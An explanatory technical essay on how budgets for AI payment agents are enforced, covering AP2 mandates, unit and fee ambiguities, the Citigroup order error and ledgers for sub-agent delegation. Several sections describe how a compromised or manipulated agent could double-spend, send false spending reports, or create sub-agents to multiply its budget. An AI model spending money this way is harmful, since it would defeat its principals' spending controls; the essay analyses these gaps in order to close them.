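An open Payment Mandate could realistically involve two credential providers, because it can list several acceptable ways to pay. The specification's example lists a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. If the card is in one wallet and the UPI account is in another, each wallet may have a record of only part of the spending. AP2 also lets a merchant act as a credential provider. If both merchants do so, the situation is exactly the one in the GitHub example.

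The two-mandate case is different because even a perfect ledger that follows AP2's budget rule approves both payments. Suppose the principal wants a lamp from one shop and a rug from another, with a total budget of $100. In version 0.2, an open Payment Mandate must refer to one open Checkout Mandate, and a Checkout Mandate that lists items requires all of them to be bought in a single order. Buying from two shops therefore seems to require two pairs of mandates. The budget rule counts only what the agent has spent "using this Payment Mandate", so if each Payment Mandate has a $100 budget, the agent can spend $200.

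Splitting the budget into $50 and $50 prevents that but blocks a $60 lamp and a $30 rug, much as the lower cap blocked the desk and chair. The principal could also leave the item list out of the Checkout Mandate. Both shops could then share one budget, but the agent could buy anything they sell. Version 0.2 budgets work better for repeated orders of the same things, such as cat food from whichever shop is cheapest this month, than for a list of errands.

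### What the protocol does about double spending

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes a related attack, "double spend", in which a compromised agent tries to approve several orders under the same open mandate. The agent must not sign overlapping closed mandates unless it has receipts showing that the earlier ones were rejected. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, which in a technical specification makes the check optional. The duty to avoid overlap therefore falls on the agent, which is the compromised component in this attack.

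AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests a way around this. Deterministic code can control the agent's signing key and inspect each closed mandate before signing it. A language model manipulated by a malicious web page could then request a second payment but couldn't sign the mandate for it. This works only if the code is separate from the model, which a credential provider can't determine from a valid signature.

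Read literally, the ban on overlap rules out repeat purchases. It allows the agent to reuse an open mandate only after a rejection, so the mandate would end after one successful purchase and the budget constraint would never have earlier spending to count. A mandate with agent recurrence has to be an exception, but version 0.2 doesn't state that exception.

By contrast, a credential provider must check the budget, along with every other constraint in the open mandate. If it can't evaluate a constraint, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error, and the system can then bring the principal back to approve the purchase in person. A provider that knows its record is incomplete should return this error. But a provider whose ledger shows zero may not know that another provider has already paid out $60.

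The protocol has changed little since May. The budget rule had the same wording in late August, and version 0.2 was still the documented version on 20 November. The rule requires a running total but doesn't specify how two providers would share one. Further development now takes place at the FIDO Alliance, where a payments working group will evaluate AP2 as a foundation for its own specifications, according to the Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for participants in a card payment to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do. A bank could then see that the limit is $100, but to enforce it, the bank would also need to know how much of it the agent has already used.

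### Three places to keep the total

The GitHub example developed from issue 207, which was about who would enforce a budget once an agent shopped at several merchants. It concerned an older kind of mandate, the IntentMandate, under which overspending would be resolved afterwards in a dispute. An earlier GitHub request was for a compulsory budget field, partly because shoe prices vary so much that "Buy me some red shoes" seemed too vague to bind anyone. A contributor named ravyg then wrote code for an optional field. Issue 207 explained that the field alone wouldn't be enough and outlined three ways to track the total.

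| Method | Whom the merchants must trust | Who learns about earlier spending | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports its spending | the agent | each merchant, as a single figure | a false or outdated report |
| Merchants sign a running record | earlier merchants, and the agent to show the latest copy | every later merchant, purchase by purchase | an old copy, or two merchants adding to the same copy |
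| An outside service keeps the ledger | the service | the service | an outage, or a merchant that doesn't call |

Self-reporting is simple and reveals little, but a compromised agent can tell every merchant it has spent nothing. Self-reporting becomes much stronger if the code that controls the signing key keeps the total. Every autonomous payment needs a signature from that key, so this code can count payments across different wallets and networks. It could also add up spending across two mandates for the same task, which a credential provider can't easily do because it doesn't know the two are related. The merchants and providers would then have to trust the company that supplies the agent, but no longer the language model. If the company runs copies of the key on several machines, the copies need their own shared ledger.

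A running record of purchases signed by merchants doesn't stop a dishonest agent from exceeding the budget. After merchant A signs an entry for $60, the agent can't alter or forge that entry, but it can show merchant B a copy of the record from before the purchase. Every signature on that copy is valid and the total is still zero, because the signatures prove that the entries are real but not that the list is complete. This method also reveals the principal's purchases to each new shop, as noted in the issue, which makes it the least private option.

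An outside service avoids both problems, because the agent can't hide a payment from it and the merchants don't see one another's sales. But in issue 207's version, the service issues signed statements of the remaining budget, so an agent could get one showing $100 and present it to both merchants before either sale reaches the ledger. Even with a signature, checking the budget and holding the money are still separate steps. The May example improves on this by replacing the statement with a hold.

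The service receives the time, amount and merchant of each purchase, even if it never receives a description of what the agent bought. If the service goes offline, merchants must either refuse sales that the principal would accept (over-restriction) or sell without checking the budget (over-permission). For a small household budget, refusing seems the better default, since delaying a purchase usually does less harm than spending without a limit.

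The credential provider is already an outside service of this kind in many payments. It has to approve the payment anyway, so giving it the ledger adds no new dependency and reveals little that it wouldn't already see. Requiring all payments under a mandate to go through one provider stops the two merchants from together charging more than $100, but it limits the choice of how to pay. A separate authority is worth adding mainly when the principal wants to pay from several accounts. A prepaid card loaded with $100 has a similar effect and needs no new protocol, because its balance serves as the ledger.

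### A limit on amounts where the principal meant a number of payments

A shared ledger also has to count the right thing. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that pays a batch of bills for a business. The business approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, one alternative recipient for each, and a rule that at most one recipient may change. Later the business decides to redirect the 12-unit payment. The payments are due before the payment service can verify that decision, and the agent still has valid permission for all eight possible transfers.

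Suppose an attacker now controls the agent. The service could limit either the total value of redirected payments or their number. A value limit must be at least 12 units to allow the legitimate change to the largest payment. The attacker can then send the 12-unit payment to the old recipient and redirect the three 4-unit payments, which also total 12, so 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the service instead allows one redirected payment of any size, the attacker can misdirect only 16 units, by sending the 12-unit payment to the old recipient and one 4-unit payment to its alternative recipient.

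Here "at most one change" became "at most 12 units of changes", which replaced a limit on a count with a limit on a sum. The specification loss is the number of changes. In the furniture example, a limit on a sum became a limit on each payment. Both substitutes permit everything the principal would accept and some things the principal wouldn't.

Without extra information, no rule can guarantee that fewer than 16 units go to the wrong recipients. Redirecting one 4-unit payment and leaving the rest alone is also an approved plan, so the service has to allow it. If the business chose to redirect the 12-unit payment, carrying out the 4-unit plan instead sends exactly 16 units to the wrong recipients. The service can't tell which plan the business chose until it can verify the decision.

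Zheng and colleagues extend this to any number of payments with at most q changes, where each alternative has the same amount as the original. Let H be the sum of the q largest payments. Among the remaining payments, let K be the largest sum of any selection that does not exceed H, and let S be the sum of the q largest (or of all of them, if fewer than q remain). The worst possible loss is H + K with the tightest workable limit on value and H + S with a limit on number. In the example, H is 12, K is 12 and S is 4. The two limits are equally good if all payments are the same size, or if the principal allows changes to at least half of them.

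With n payments and q permitted changes, where n is greater than 2q, counting changes can reduce the worst loss by at most a fraction (n − 2q) / (2(n − q)). For four payments and one permitted change, the limit is one third. The drop from 24 to 16 reaches that limit, so no other example with these numbers of payments and changes would favour counting more.

Results on larger sets of payments were more modest. Zheng and colleagues took 356,613 amounts from AMLSim, IBM's simulator of financial transactions, and 1,980 amounts from a catalogue of test scenarios, and grouped them into batches in which a quarter of the payments could change:

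| Payments in a batch | Permitted changes | Reduction in worst loss, AMLSim | Reduction in worst loss, catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.20% | 2.88% |
| 8 | 2 | 14.38% | 8.40% |
| 16 | 4 | 16.23% | 10.12% |
| 32 | 8 | 16.71% | 12.18% |
| 64 | 16 | 16.88% | 12.52% |

With only one permitted change, the reduction on AMLSim amounts fell to 2.62% for batches of 32 and 1.32% for batches of 64. When the researchers kept the catalogue's original payment sequences, the reduction was 2.69%. They also ran one batch of eight payments on a local copy of payment software from MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. Both limits allowed all 37 approved plans, and counting cut the worst loss by 13.74%.

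These figures are the most an attacker could misdirect and don't measure how often attacks happen. The researchers constructed the alternative recipients and the permitted changes, and they haven't tested the method with AP2. The delay central to their model does occur in ordinary payments, though. They cite an audit of the City University of New York, which found that someone had cashed a cheque before the university stopped it and that a duplicate payment of $544 was never recovered. If a payment can wait until the service has verified the current plan, waiting removes the risk and neither limit is needed.

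Their rules for the ledger also apply to the lamp and the rug. Every valid permission for the same batch must draw on the same record, and signing a new permission must not refill the allowance. By that standard, two mandates for one errand should share one $100 total. AP2 would need a way to mark them as parts of the same task.

AP2 can limit the number of payments as well as their value, but its maximum number of occurrences counts every payment under the mandate. Enforcing "at most one change of recipient" would need a new constraint that counts only redirected payments. Someone would also have to recognise from the payer's words that the payer cared about the number of changes. Zheng and colleagues leave that step to the payer or a trusted service, and say that extracting such rules automatically from natural language has not been validated.

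## The same number read differently: units, fees and periods

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the wrong box. The box took a number of index units, each worth $7,684.40, so the software built an order worth about $444 billion. No AI agent was involved, but an agent can make the same mistake whenever it copies a figure from an instruction into a field that uses a different unit.

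### How $58 million became $444 billion

The firm's two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later reconstructed what happened. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a client had asked the firm to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting exposure. A tool for working out which shares to sell was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly. That system accepted an order's size either as "Notional", a value in dollars, or as "Quantity", a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million under "Quantity", and the system created orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

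The trader then looked at a field that normally shows the value of the order. The field multiplies the quantity by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field displayed −58,000,000, close enough to what the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

Next came a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which traders can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which they can. One soft block applied to any order worth more than $100 million in total, but its message was at the bottom of the list and didn't include the total because price data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A final box gave the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked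 OK.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution system was designed to spread the sales over the day, so the trader had time to notice an unexpected position in another program and cancel the order after about 14 minutes. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. A European share index fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, partly for weak controls going back to 2018.

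The main hard block limited each stock order to $2 billion. On its own, that rule allows 349 orders to total $698 billion, so it had the same gap as a per-transaction limit on a furniture budget. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped the whole order in London. The firm added a $4 billion limit on the total eleven days later. A limit that high catches only very large errors. It would still allow a $30 million order that a unit error had multiplied by 100, to $3 billion.

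The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately instead of following trades across several systems. A test of the order system alone could pass, because entering 58 million in a "Quantity" field correctly produces an order for 58 million units.

### Cents or dollars in AP2

The payment limits in an AP2 mandate could be wrong by a factor of 100. AP2 expresses payment amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so 27999 means $279.99. Its amount range, which limits each payment, is also supposed to be in whole cents. But the example beside that definition has a minimum of 10.00 and a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents, so its writer was presumably thinking of dollars.

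The budget constraint is less clear. Its maximum is a "number" with no stated unit, and the example is 1000.00. A complete sample mandate further down the page has a maximum of 20000 and a payment of 19900, which make sense as cents ($200 and $199).

| Figure | Read as dollars | Read as cents |
|---|---|---|
| 100.50, amount range example | $100.50 | about $1 |
| 1000.00, budget example | $1,000 | $10 |
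| 20000, sample mandate | $20,000 | $200 |

Suppose a principal sets a total budget of $100. If the agent writes 10000, meaning cents, and the credential provider reads it as dollars, the agent can spend $10,000. If the agent writes 100, meaning dollars, and the provider reads it as cents, the budget is $1 and almost every purchase fails. The principal will soon notice the $1 budget, but the $10,000 budget could go unnoticed for months because every ordinary purchase passes. A provider could also mix the two units within one check. If it compares a payment of 19900 (in cents) with a budget of 1000.00 (in dollars), it will refuse a $199 purchase under a $1,000 budget.

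Strict software would reject 100.50 because the field requires a whole number. It might accept 10.00, which many programs treat as the whole number 10, so a minimum of ten dollars would become ten cents.

Neither example had changed in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* by late August 2026. The documentation also lists the price of the same pair of sneakers as 199.0 in a merchant's order and 19900 in the payment mandate. AP2 leaves the format of the merchant's order to other specifications, so an agent may have to convert between formats during a single purchase. Version 0.1 of AP2 also used decimal amounts such as 120.0, so a developer who updates old code without converting the amounts will be wrong by a factor of 100.

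Whole cents don't work for every currency either. Replo (2026), which makes software for online shops, changed its order amounts from decimals to whole numbers in July. Under the new format, 1999 can mean $19.99, 1,999 yen or 1.999 Kuwaiti dinars, because the yen has no smaller unit in this format and the dinar has three decimal places. Software that divides every figure by 100 would cut a limit of 30,000 yen to 300 yen. It would also raise a limit of 30 dinars, stored as 30000, to 300 dinars. Replo still sends the old format to programs that request the old version, so their units don't change without warning.

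### One cap for all payees or one for each

A limit in the right unit can still apply to the wrong group of payments. Dakota runs a platform on which AI agents can make payments for businesses. Its mandates can include a cap that all payees share, a separate cap for each payee, or both.

Suppose a business has three suppliers and tells its agent to spend up to 10,000 a month on them. A shared cap of 10,000 limits the total to 10,000, but a cap of 10,000 per payee allows 30,000. Under the per-payee cap, adding a fourth supplier raises the total to 40,000 without changing any amount in the mandate, and listing the maximum of 32 payees raises it to 320,000. Dakota says that confusing these caps is the most common way for a mandate to authorize more than intended, though it doesn't publish figures on how often this happens.

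The result resembles what happened with the $100 budget that two merchants checked separately, but in that case the rule was right and the records were incomplete. This rule gives each payee a separate budget, so a shared ledger would still enforce the wrong limit.

Dakota's *Amend a mandate* now requires anyone who adds a payee to an existing mandate to make sure the mandate also has an overall ceiling. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget. Without a ceiling, an agent could pay 10,000 to each of three suppliers, wait for someone to replace one of them, and pay 10,000 more.

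The safeguard is incomplete because the ceiling can limit the number of payments instead of their total value. If the business sets a ceiling of ten payments a month and adds its fourth supplier, the agent can send one payment of 10,000 to each supplier, for a total of 40,000, unless the mandate also limits the size of each payment. To hold the total at 10,000, the business needs a shared cap on the amount.

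### Fees and failed payments

"Up to 100 per payment" could limit the amount the supplier receives or the amount that leaves the payer's account. Dakota counts what leaves the account, including any fee charged by the developer whose software uses the platform. If that fee is 10, a payment of 100 counts as 110, so a cap of 100 blocks it.

If a monthly cap of 1,000 includes fees, the agent can make nine payments of 100, which cost 990 with fees, and the suppliers receive 900. That is over-restriction if the business meant to pay its suppliers 1,000. If the cap excluded fees, the agent could make ten payments, which would cost 1,100. That is over-permission if the business had only 1,000 to spend. Counting fees is probably the safer default, since people usually set a budget to control what they spend, but the person setting the limit needs to know about the fee.

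Failed payments create a similar problem for limits on the number of payments. AP2 counts approvals and how often an agent has presented a mandate, whereas Zheng and colleagues count only payments that settle. They note that a system combining their method with AP2 would need explicit rules for converting one count into the other. For example, if a subscription allows 12 monthly payments and one fails after the agent has presented the mandate, a system that counts presentations could stop the subscription after 11 successful payments.

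### When the month ends

Dakota's monthly limits reset at the end of the calendar month in UTC, the international reference time. In Dakota's example, a customer whose clock is one hour ahead of UTC has a payment due at 00:25 on 1 August. In UTC it is still 23:25 on 31 July, so the payment counts towards July's budget. If the same customer schedules ten daily payments starting at 00:25 on 29 July, four count towards July's budget, although only three fall in July on the customer's calendar. For a customer in New York, the July budget ends at 20:00 on 31 July.

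Calendar months also let an agent spend a full month's budget just before the reset and another just after it. With a limit of 10,000 a month, the agent could spend 20,000 within minutes. A limit on any 30-day period would prevent that, but Dakota rejected this option because it would wrongly block some regular payments. If a bill uses the whole budget on the 15th of every month, the March payment would be blocked because it usually comes only 28 days after the February one.

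AP2's rule for monthly payments doesn't define how long a month is or which time zone applies, so one verifier could accept the March payment and another could refuse it.

### A replaced mandate starts from zero

Suppose an agent has spent 9,000 of its 10,000 limit for July, and the business decides to raise the limit to 20,000. Dakota originally had no way to edit a mandate, so the business had to cancel the old one and create another. Dakota records spending separately for each mandate, so the new one started from zero. The agent could therefore spend another 20,000, for a total of 29,000 in July. Each mandate worked correctly, but the business had meant the limit to cover the whole month.

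Dakota has since added amendments, which keep the record of past spending:

| Change after spending 9,000 in July | Left to spend in July | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the limit to 20,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| Cancel, then create a mandate with a limit of 20,000 | 20,000 | 29,000 |
| Amend the limit to 5,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

Lowering the limit to 5,000 stops all further payments in July, because the agent has already spent more than that. A business that says "cut it to 5,000" may have wanted this, or may have wanted the new limit to start in August. Dakota advises developers to explain this to users, to whom reducing a limit and stopping payments feel like different requests.

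A business can't amend the period of a limit, the currency or the payment network, so changing a monthly limit to a weekly one still requires a new mandate, which counts spending from zero. Someone other than the holder of the agent's payment key has to approve the new mandate, which offers some protection. But that person may see a reasonable limit of 20,000 and not realise that the agent has already spent 9,000.

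### What typed fields and a read-back would catch

A typed field accepts an amount only in a specified form, which can include its unit. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase uses one, called *Amount*, for payment caps in its developer tools. It consists of a whole number of the asset's smallest units and a label for the asset, such as a particular digital currency. Coinbase recommends the label but doesn't require it, and a developer who leaves it out loses much of the protection against misreading the number.

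In a read-back, the system tells the user what it is about to do and asks for confirmation. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy before it shops on its own. The read-back of a limit has to come from the stored rule, because an agent that has written 10000 into a field that takes dollars may still remember the instruction correctly and tell the user "$100 in all".

| Misreading | Would a typed field catch it? | A read-back that would reveal it |
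|---|---|---|
| Index units instead of dollars | yes, if the user must enter the unit too | "Sell shares worth $444 billion" |
| Dollars instead of cents | yes | "Spend up to $10,000 in all" |
| Cap per payee instead of a shared cap | no, both are amounts per month | "Spend up to 30,000 a month across three suppliers" |
| Fee counted towards the limit | only with separate types for money sent and money received | "A payment of 100 costs 110, which is over the limit" |
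| Month in UTC instead of local time | only if the field includes a time zone | "The July budget ends at 8 p.m. on 31 July" |
| New mandate instead of a higher limit | no | "Spend 20,000 more in July, on top of 9,000 already spent" |

Payment systems should have typed fields because they are easy to add and work without the user's attention. But they catch only differences that the type expresses. For example, an agent that picks the per-payee cap can still fill it in with a valid amount in the right currency.

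The useful read-backs all require a calculation, such as multiplying the cap by the number of payees or adding past spending, and that calculation needs reliable data. When Citigroup's software lacked a price, it should have left the value blank or stopped the order, because using −1 made the check repeat the trader's own input. The user also has to read the result. The trader's last screen showed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. A hard block doesn't depend on anyone reading a screen. The FCA found that a limit on the total value or a limit on each order relative to the stock's average daily trading would have cancelled every order, but both were missing.

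## A budget handed down to sub-agents

An agent can have the right budget in the right unit and still overspend it by delegating. Suppose a person gives an agent a total of $100 for a children's party, and the agent assigns the food, decorations and games to three sub-agents. If it sets each sub-agent's limit separately, the limits can add up to far more than $100, and the party can go over budget without any sub-agent breaking its own limit.

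### A ceiling on each token

In *AIP* (2026), Prakash describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets an agent prove who authorized it and what it may do. The proof is a token, a digital permission made up of signed blocks. The person's system signs the first block, which lists the permitted tools and sets a budget, an expiry time and a limit on further delegation. An agent that delegates adds its own signed block with the sub-agent's identity and limits. Whoever receives the token can check every block, and the check fails if a later block raises the budget or adds a tool.

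In one example, a person authorizes 500 cents for research, and the first agent sets a limit of 100 cents for a specialist. The check confirms that 100 is no more than 500. But nothing subtracts the 100 from the 500, so the first agent could give the same limit to any number of other specialists. Prakash states that the budget is a ceiling on each token, not a running balance, and leaves tracking the total to the runtime, the software that runs the agents. When a sub-agent presents its token, the receiving server checks that the budget isn't negative but doesn't count what the sub-agent has already spent.

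The runtime has little information about what sub-agents spend. A sub-agent may add a final block that records its costs, but this block is optional, comes after the spending, and is only the sub-agent's own account unless someone else countersigns it. The protocol is also meant to work between organisations, so if a different company runs each of the three sub-agents, each company's runtime may have a record of only one of them.

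Prakash tried 100 times to widen a token, for example by raising its budget, and the software rejected every attempt. It also rejected all 600 attacks in six categories, such as forged and expired tokens. None of these attacks involved several sub-agents overspending one budget. Mismatched units could also cause errors, since the budget field holds whole cents but one example writes its budgets as 5.00, 0.50 and 0.10.

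### How $100 becomes $900

The rule "No child may have more than its parent" limits what each agent can spend, but not what they can spend together. The party agent, which has $100, can obey it by giving each of its three sub-agents a ceiling of $100. The food sub-agent then delegates the cake, the drinks and the snacks to three agents with $100 each, and the other two sub-agents do the same with their own tasks. Those nine agents can spend $900 in total. If the agents above them also shop, the whole tree can spend $100 + $300 + $900 = $1,300.

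If every agent passes a budget B unchanged to n sub-agents, the agents k steps down can together spend B × nᵏ. The Agent Identity Protocol allows three steps of delegation by default, so the agents at the last step could spend a total of $2,700. They could spend even more, because the token alone doesn't keep each sub-agent's total within its ceiling.

Dakota's cap per payee had a similar flaw, because adding a supplier raised the total. But someone at the business had to add the supplier. Here, the agent can multiply the budget itself by creating short-lived sub-agents. For each one, it generates a new key and adds a block to the token, with no registration.

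Giving each sub-agent a smaller ceiling than its parent's limits total spending only if the ceilings are small enough. Suppose an agent with a $100 ceiling gives each of three sub-agents half that amount, and each of them does the same. The first three can spend $150 in total, and the next nine can spend $225. The total stops growing from one level to the next only if each sub-agent gets at most a third of its parent's ceiling.

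*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why narrowing permissions can't keep sub-agents within a shared budget. Two sub-agents can both have permission to make the same purchase, but only one of them may spend the last dollar. Because money, unlike a permission, can't be copied, a budget needs a rule for subtracting from the total.

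### The rule that bounds the total

For each agent, the money it received must equal the money it has spent, the allowances it has given out and the money it has kept:

received = spent + given out + kept

None of these amounts may be negative. The party agent could divide its $100 like this:

| Agent | Received | Spent | Given out | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party agent | $100 | $5 | $90 | $5 |
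| Food | $50 | $0 | $45 | $5 |
| Decorations | $25 | $20 | $0 | $5 |
| Games | $15 | $15 | $0 | $0 |
| Cake | $30 | $28 | $0 | $2 |
| Drinks | $15 | $10 | $0 | $5 |

Every allowance appears twice, once as money a parent gave out and once as money a child received. Adding the equations for all six agents therefore cancels the allowances and leaves the original $100 equal to the $78 the agents spent plus the $22 they kept. Since no agent can keep a negative amount, total spending can't exceed $100, however many sub-agents there are.

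*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses a version of this rule in which an agent's own costs plus all its children's budgets must fit within the agent's budget. Software checks the whole plan before any language model runs, and retries draw on the same budget. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, reserves each sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and also debits the parent for what the sub-agent spends. An implementation has to avoid subtracting the same money twice, or a $30 purchase could use up $60 of the parent's budget.

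The condition about negative amounts matters in practice. In *Concordat* (2026), Sikaroudi presents a software library that subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's, so that the two can't spend the same money. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances. A parent with $100 could give a child −$50 and keep $150. The equation would still balance (0 − 50 + 150 = 100), so a test that only compared the totals would have passed. The child couldn't spend anything, but the parent could spend $50 too much.

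Version 0.0.4 accepts only finite amounts of zero or more. It also fixed a second error, which had let agents continue after their dollar budget ran out. The library doesn't include model prices, so a developer still has to write the code that charges dollars to the budget. Sikaroudi's experiments test whether an airline agent gets a customer's explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. They don't test budgets.

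### Four experiments with contracts

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) use the term "conservation law" for the rule that agents working on one task may not together consume more of any resource than the task's budget. Most of their budgets are in tokens, here meaning the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, not the signed permissions described above. A coordinator typically holds back 10–15% of the budget, then divides the rest equally, by the estimated difficulty of each part, or by what the agents request. When an agent finishes, its unused budget goes into a shared pool.

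They ran four experiments, mostly comparing agents that had such a contract with agents that didn't:

| Experiment | Tasks | Limits under the contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 70 programming problems | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds of revision | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved, against 60.0% without a contract |
| Research pipeline | 50 topics, three agents | shares of 100,000 tokens, at most 6 web searches for the researcher | no allocation exceeded the total |
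| Strategy modes | 50 logic puzzles | time limits of 8, 10 or 30 seconds, with more reasoning in the longer modes | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| Crisis communication | 24 scenarios | a quality threshold and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens, no significant difference in quality |

Only the research pipeline tests how a budget passes from one agent to others. An orchestrator gave separate allowances to a researcher, an analyst and a writer, and the allowances never added up to more than the total budget. But in one trial an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. A monitor gets the token count for a call only after the call returns, so it can refuse the next call but can't stop one large call from exceeding the limit.

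The rule therefore held for the allowances but not for the spending. The 16,000-token overrun is also slightly more than the largest reserve Ye and Tan recommend for a budget of 100,000, so the reserve would not have covered it if the other two agents had used their full shares. Payments are easier to keep within a budget because an enforcement point can usually check the price before any money moves.

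The experiment also doesn't test the tree that turns $100 into $900. It had only one step of delegation, and the three agents worked one after another, so they couldn't all claim the same remaining money at once.

Token use fell by 90% in the first experiment, but Ye and Tan changed several things at once. The agents without a contract had no token limit, could revise their code up to six times instead of three, and received no messages about their remaining budget. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, far below the 50,000-token limit, so the budget messages and the lower cap on revisions probably caused much of the reduction. The fall in the share of problems solved wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a real loss of a few percentage points would be hard to detect with 70 problems.

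### Whether siblings share one ceiling

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six limits on the chain of agents that leads from a person to the last sub-agent. They cover the depth of delegation, potential damage ("blast radius"), irreversible effects, sensitive data, combinations of actions across different domains, and computing cost. Each limit can only stay the same or fall from one agent to the next. Whatever a parent agent has used also counts against its sub-agent's limit, so if the limit is 100 and the parent has used 40, the sub-agent can use at most 60.

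Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's potential for damage is never greater than its parent's. But the proof follows a single chain of agents, and the total depends on all the branches. Suppose the limit is 100 and the parent has used 40 when it creates two children. Each child starts at 40 and has 60 left. If each keeps its own count, the three agents can use 40 + 60 + 60 = 160, and both chains still satisfy the theorem. If the children share one counter, they have to stop when the total reaches 100.

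The design probably has a shared counter, because Muruaga describes consumption as part of the session's state, which software outside the language model updates before each action. But the paper doesn't state that sibling sub-agents draw on the same remaining budget. All 99 of its delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, gave the expected result. They include budget exhaustion and attempts to gain wider permissions, but the published list doesn't mention siblings competing for the last of a budget.

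By default, the ceiling on the damage each agent can do falls by 30% at each step, so a compromised agent is less dangerous the further down the chain it is. This is the purpose of the theorem. The same reduction would not control a party budget, because it doesn't limit the total. If the budget were $100 and each agent had three sub-agents, the agents at the first step could spend $210 in total, and those at the second could spend $441.

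### When an agent stops before its payment does

A system that subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's budget also needs a rule for when the parent gets it back. In *L3M* (2026), a system in which agents create other agents, a parent lends part of its budget to a child and recovers the loan when the child retires. This is safe if the child's spending stops when the child does, but a payment it requested can still go through afterward.

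*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel business whose hotel agent requests a $200 payment and receives no reply. The business pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the payment provider, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost.

Their payment service therefore treats claimed and unclaimed allowances differently. A task must claim its allowance before work starts. If a trip has a budget of $500 and a task has claimed $300, retiring the allowance stops further use of it, but the $300 stays reserved. A replacement agent can receive at most the remaining $200. If no task had claimed the $300, the service would release it.

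Releasing a claimed allowance immediately would let the replacement agent spend all $500 while earlier payments of up to $300 could still go through, so the trip could cost $800. Keeping the money reserved is overly restrictive if the earlier payment never happened, but the business can correct that later. It may not be able to recover a duplicate hotel payment.

Zhu and Wang show the same problem with a budget for two payments, divided equally between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the parent. B receives the allowance and makes a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a payment that never happened looks identical to the controller to one whose reply is late.

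Their ledger has a separate category for each uncertain stage:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit has left the parent, but the child hasn't accepted it yet. Reserved money is set aside for a payment that hasn't gone out. It becomes quarantined when the payment may have reached the provider, and committed when the provider confirms it. If nobody can establish what happened, the owner can forfeit the money, treating it as permanently spent. Zhu and Wang tested the rules in small simulated systems with crashes and lost messages, and detected a deliberately faulty version that returned money after a timeout.

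The ledger must also handle branches that meet again. Suppose the food and games sub-agents both use the same tableware specialist, and the same $20 allowance reaches it through both. If the specialist adds the two amounts, it has $40 to spend. Zhu and Wang let an agent merge allowances only if they have no money in common.

Reserved money becomes available again only when someone finds out what happened to the payment. Nandi and colleagues tested several ways of finding out on a simulated payment provider, with eight cases for each. Retrying the payment or rereading the service's stored status resolved none of the eight. Asking the service to check with the provider resolved six, and in the other two the payment was still pending. The service never sent the same payment twice, however often the agents retried.

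The service doesn't yet return claimed allowances automatically, even after it has settled every payment. Nandi and colleagues used a computer proof checker to verify their rules for closing a set of payments, but those proofs don't cover spending allowances.

### Money that nobody can use

Dividing a budget equally among sub-agents can prevent a reasonable purchase. If the party agent splits $100 equally among three sub-agents and each of them does the same, the nine agents at the last step have $11.11 each. The cake agent can't buy a $12 cake, even though nobody has spent anything. Passing the full $100 down to every agent avoids this problem but allows the nine agents to spend $900 in total.

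In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) measured a small version of this trade-off. Khan first collected 110 reports about agents' spending controls from public software projects, including 63 confirmed overruns, each with a quotation from the original discussion. Khan attributed 11 of the 110 to delegation, but a second reader agreed only moderately with how Khan sorted the causes.

A common mistake, shown in Peng and Wu's example, was to check simultaneous requests against the same outdated total, so that they all passed. Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents, each making one language model call that cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). In the safer arrangements, a sub-agent could start only if 31 units were available, because the software couldn't know the exact cost in advance.

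| Arrangement | Total budget | Sub-agents that could work | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, check and record separate | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter, money held before each call | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Equal split, 20 each | 60 | 0 | 0 |
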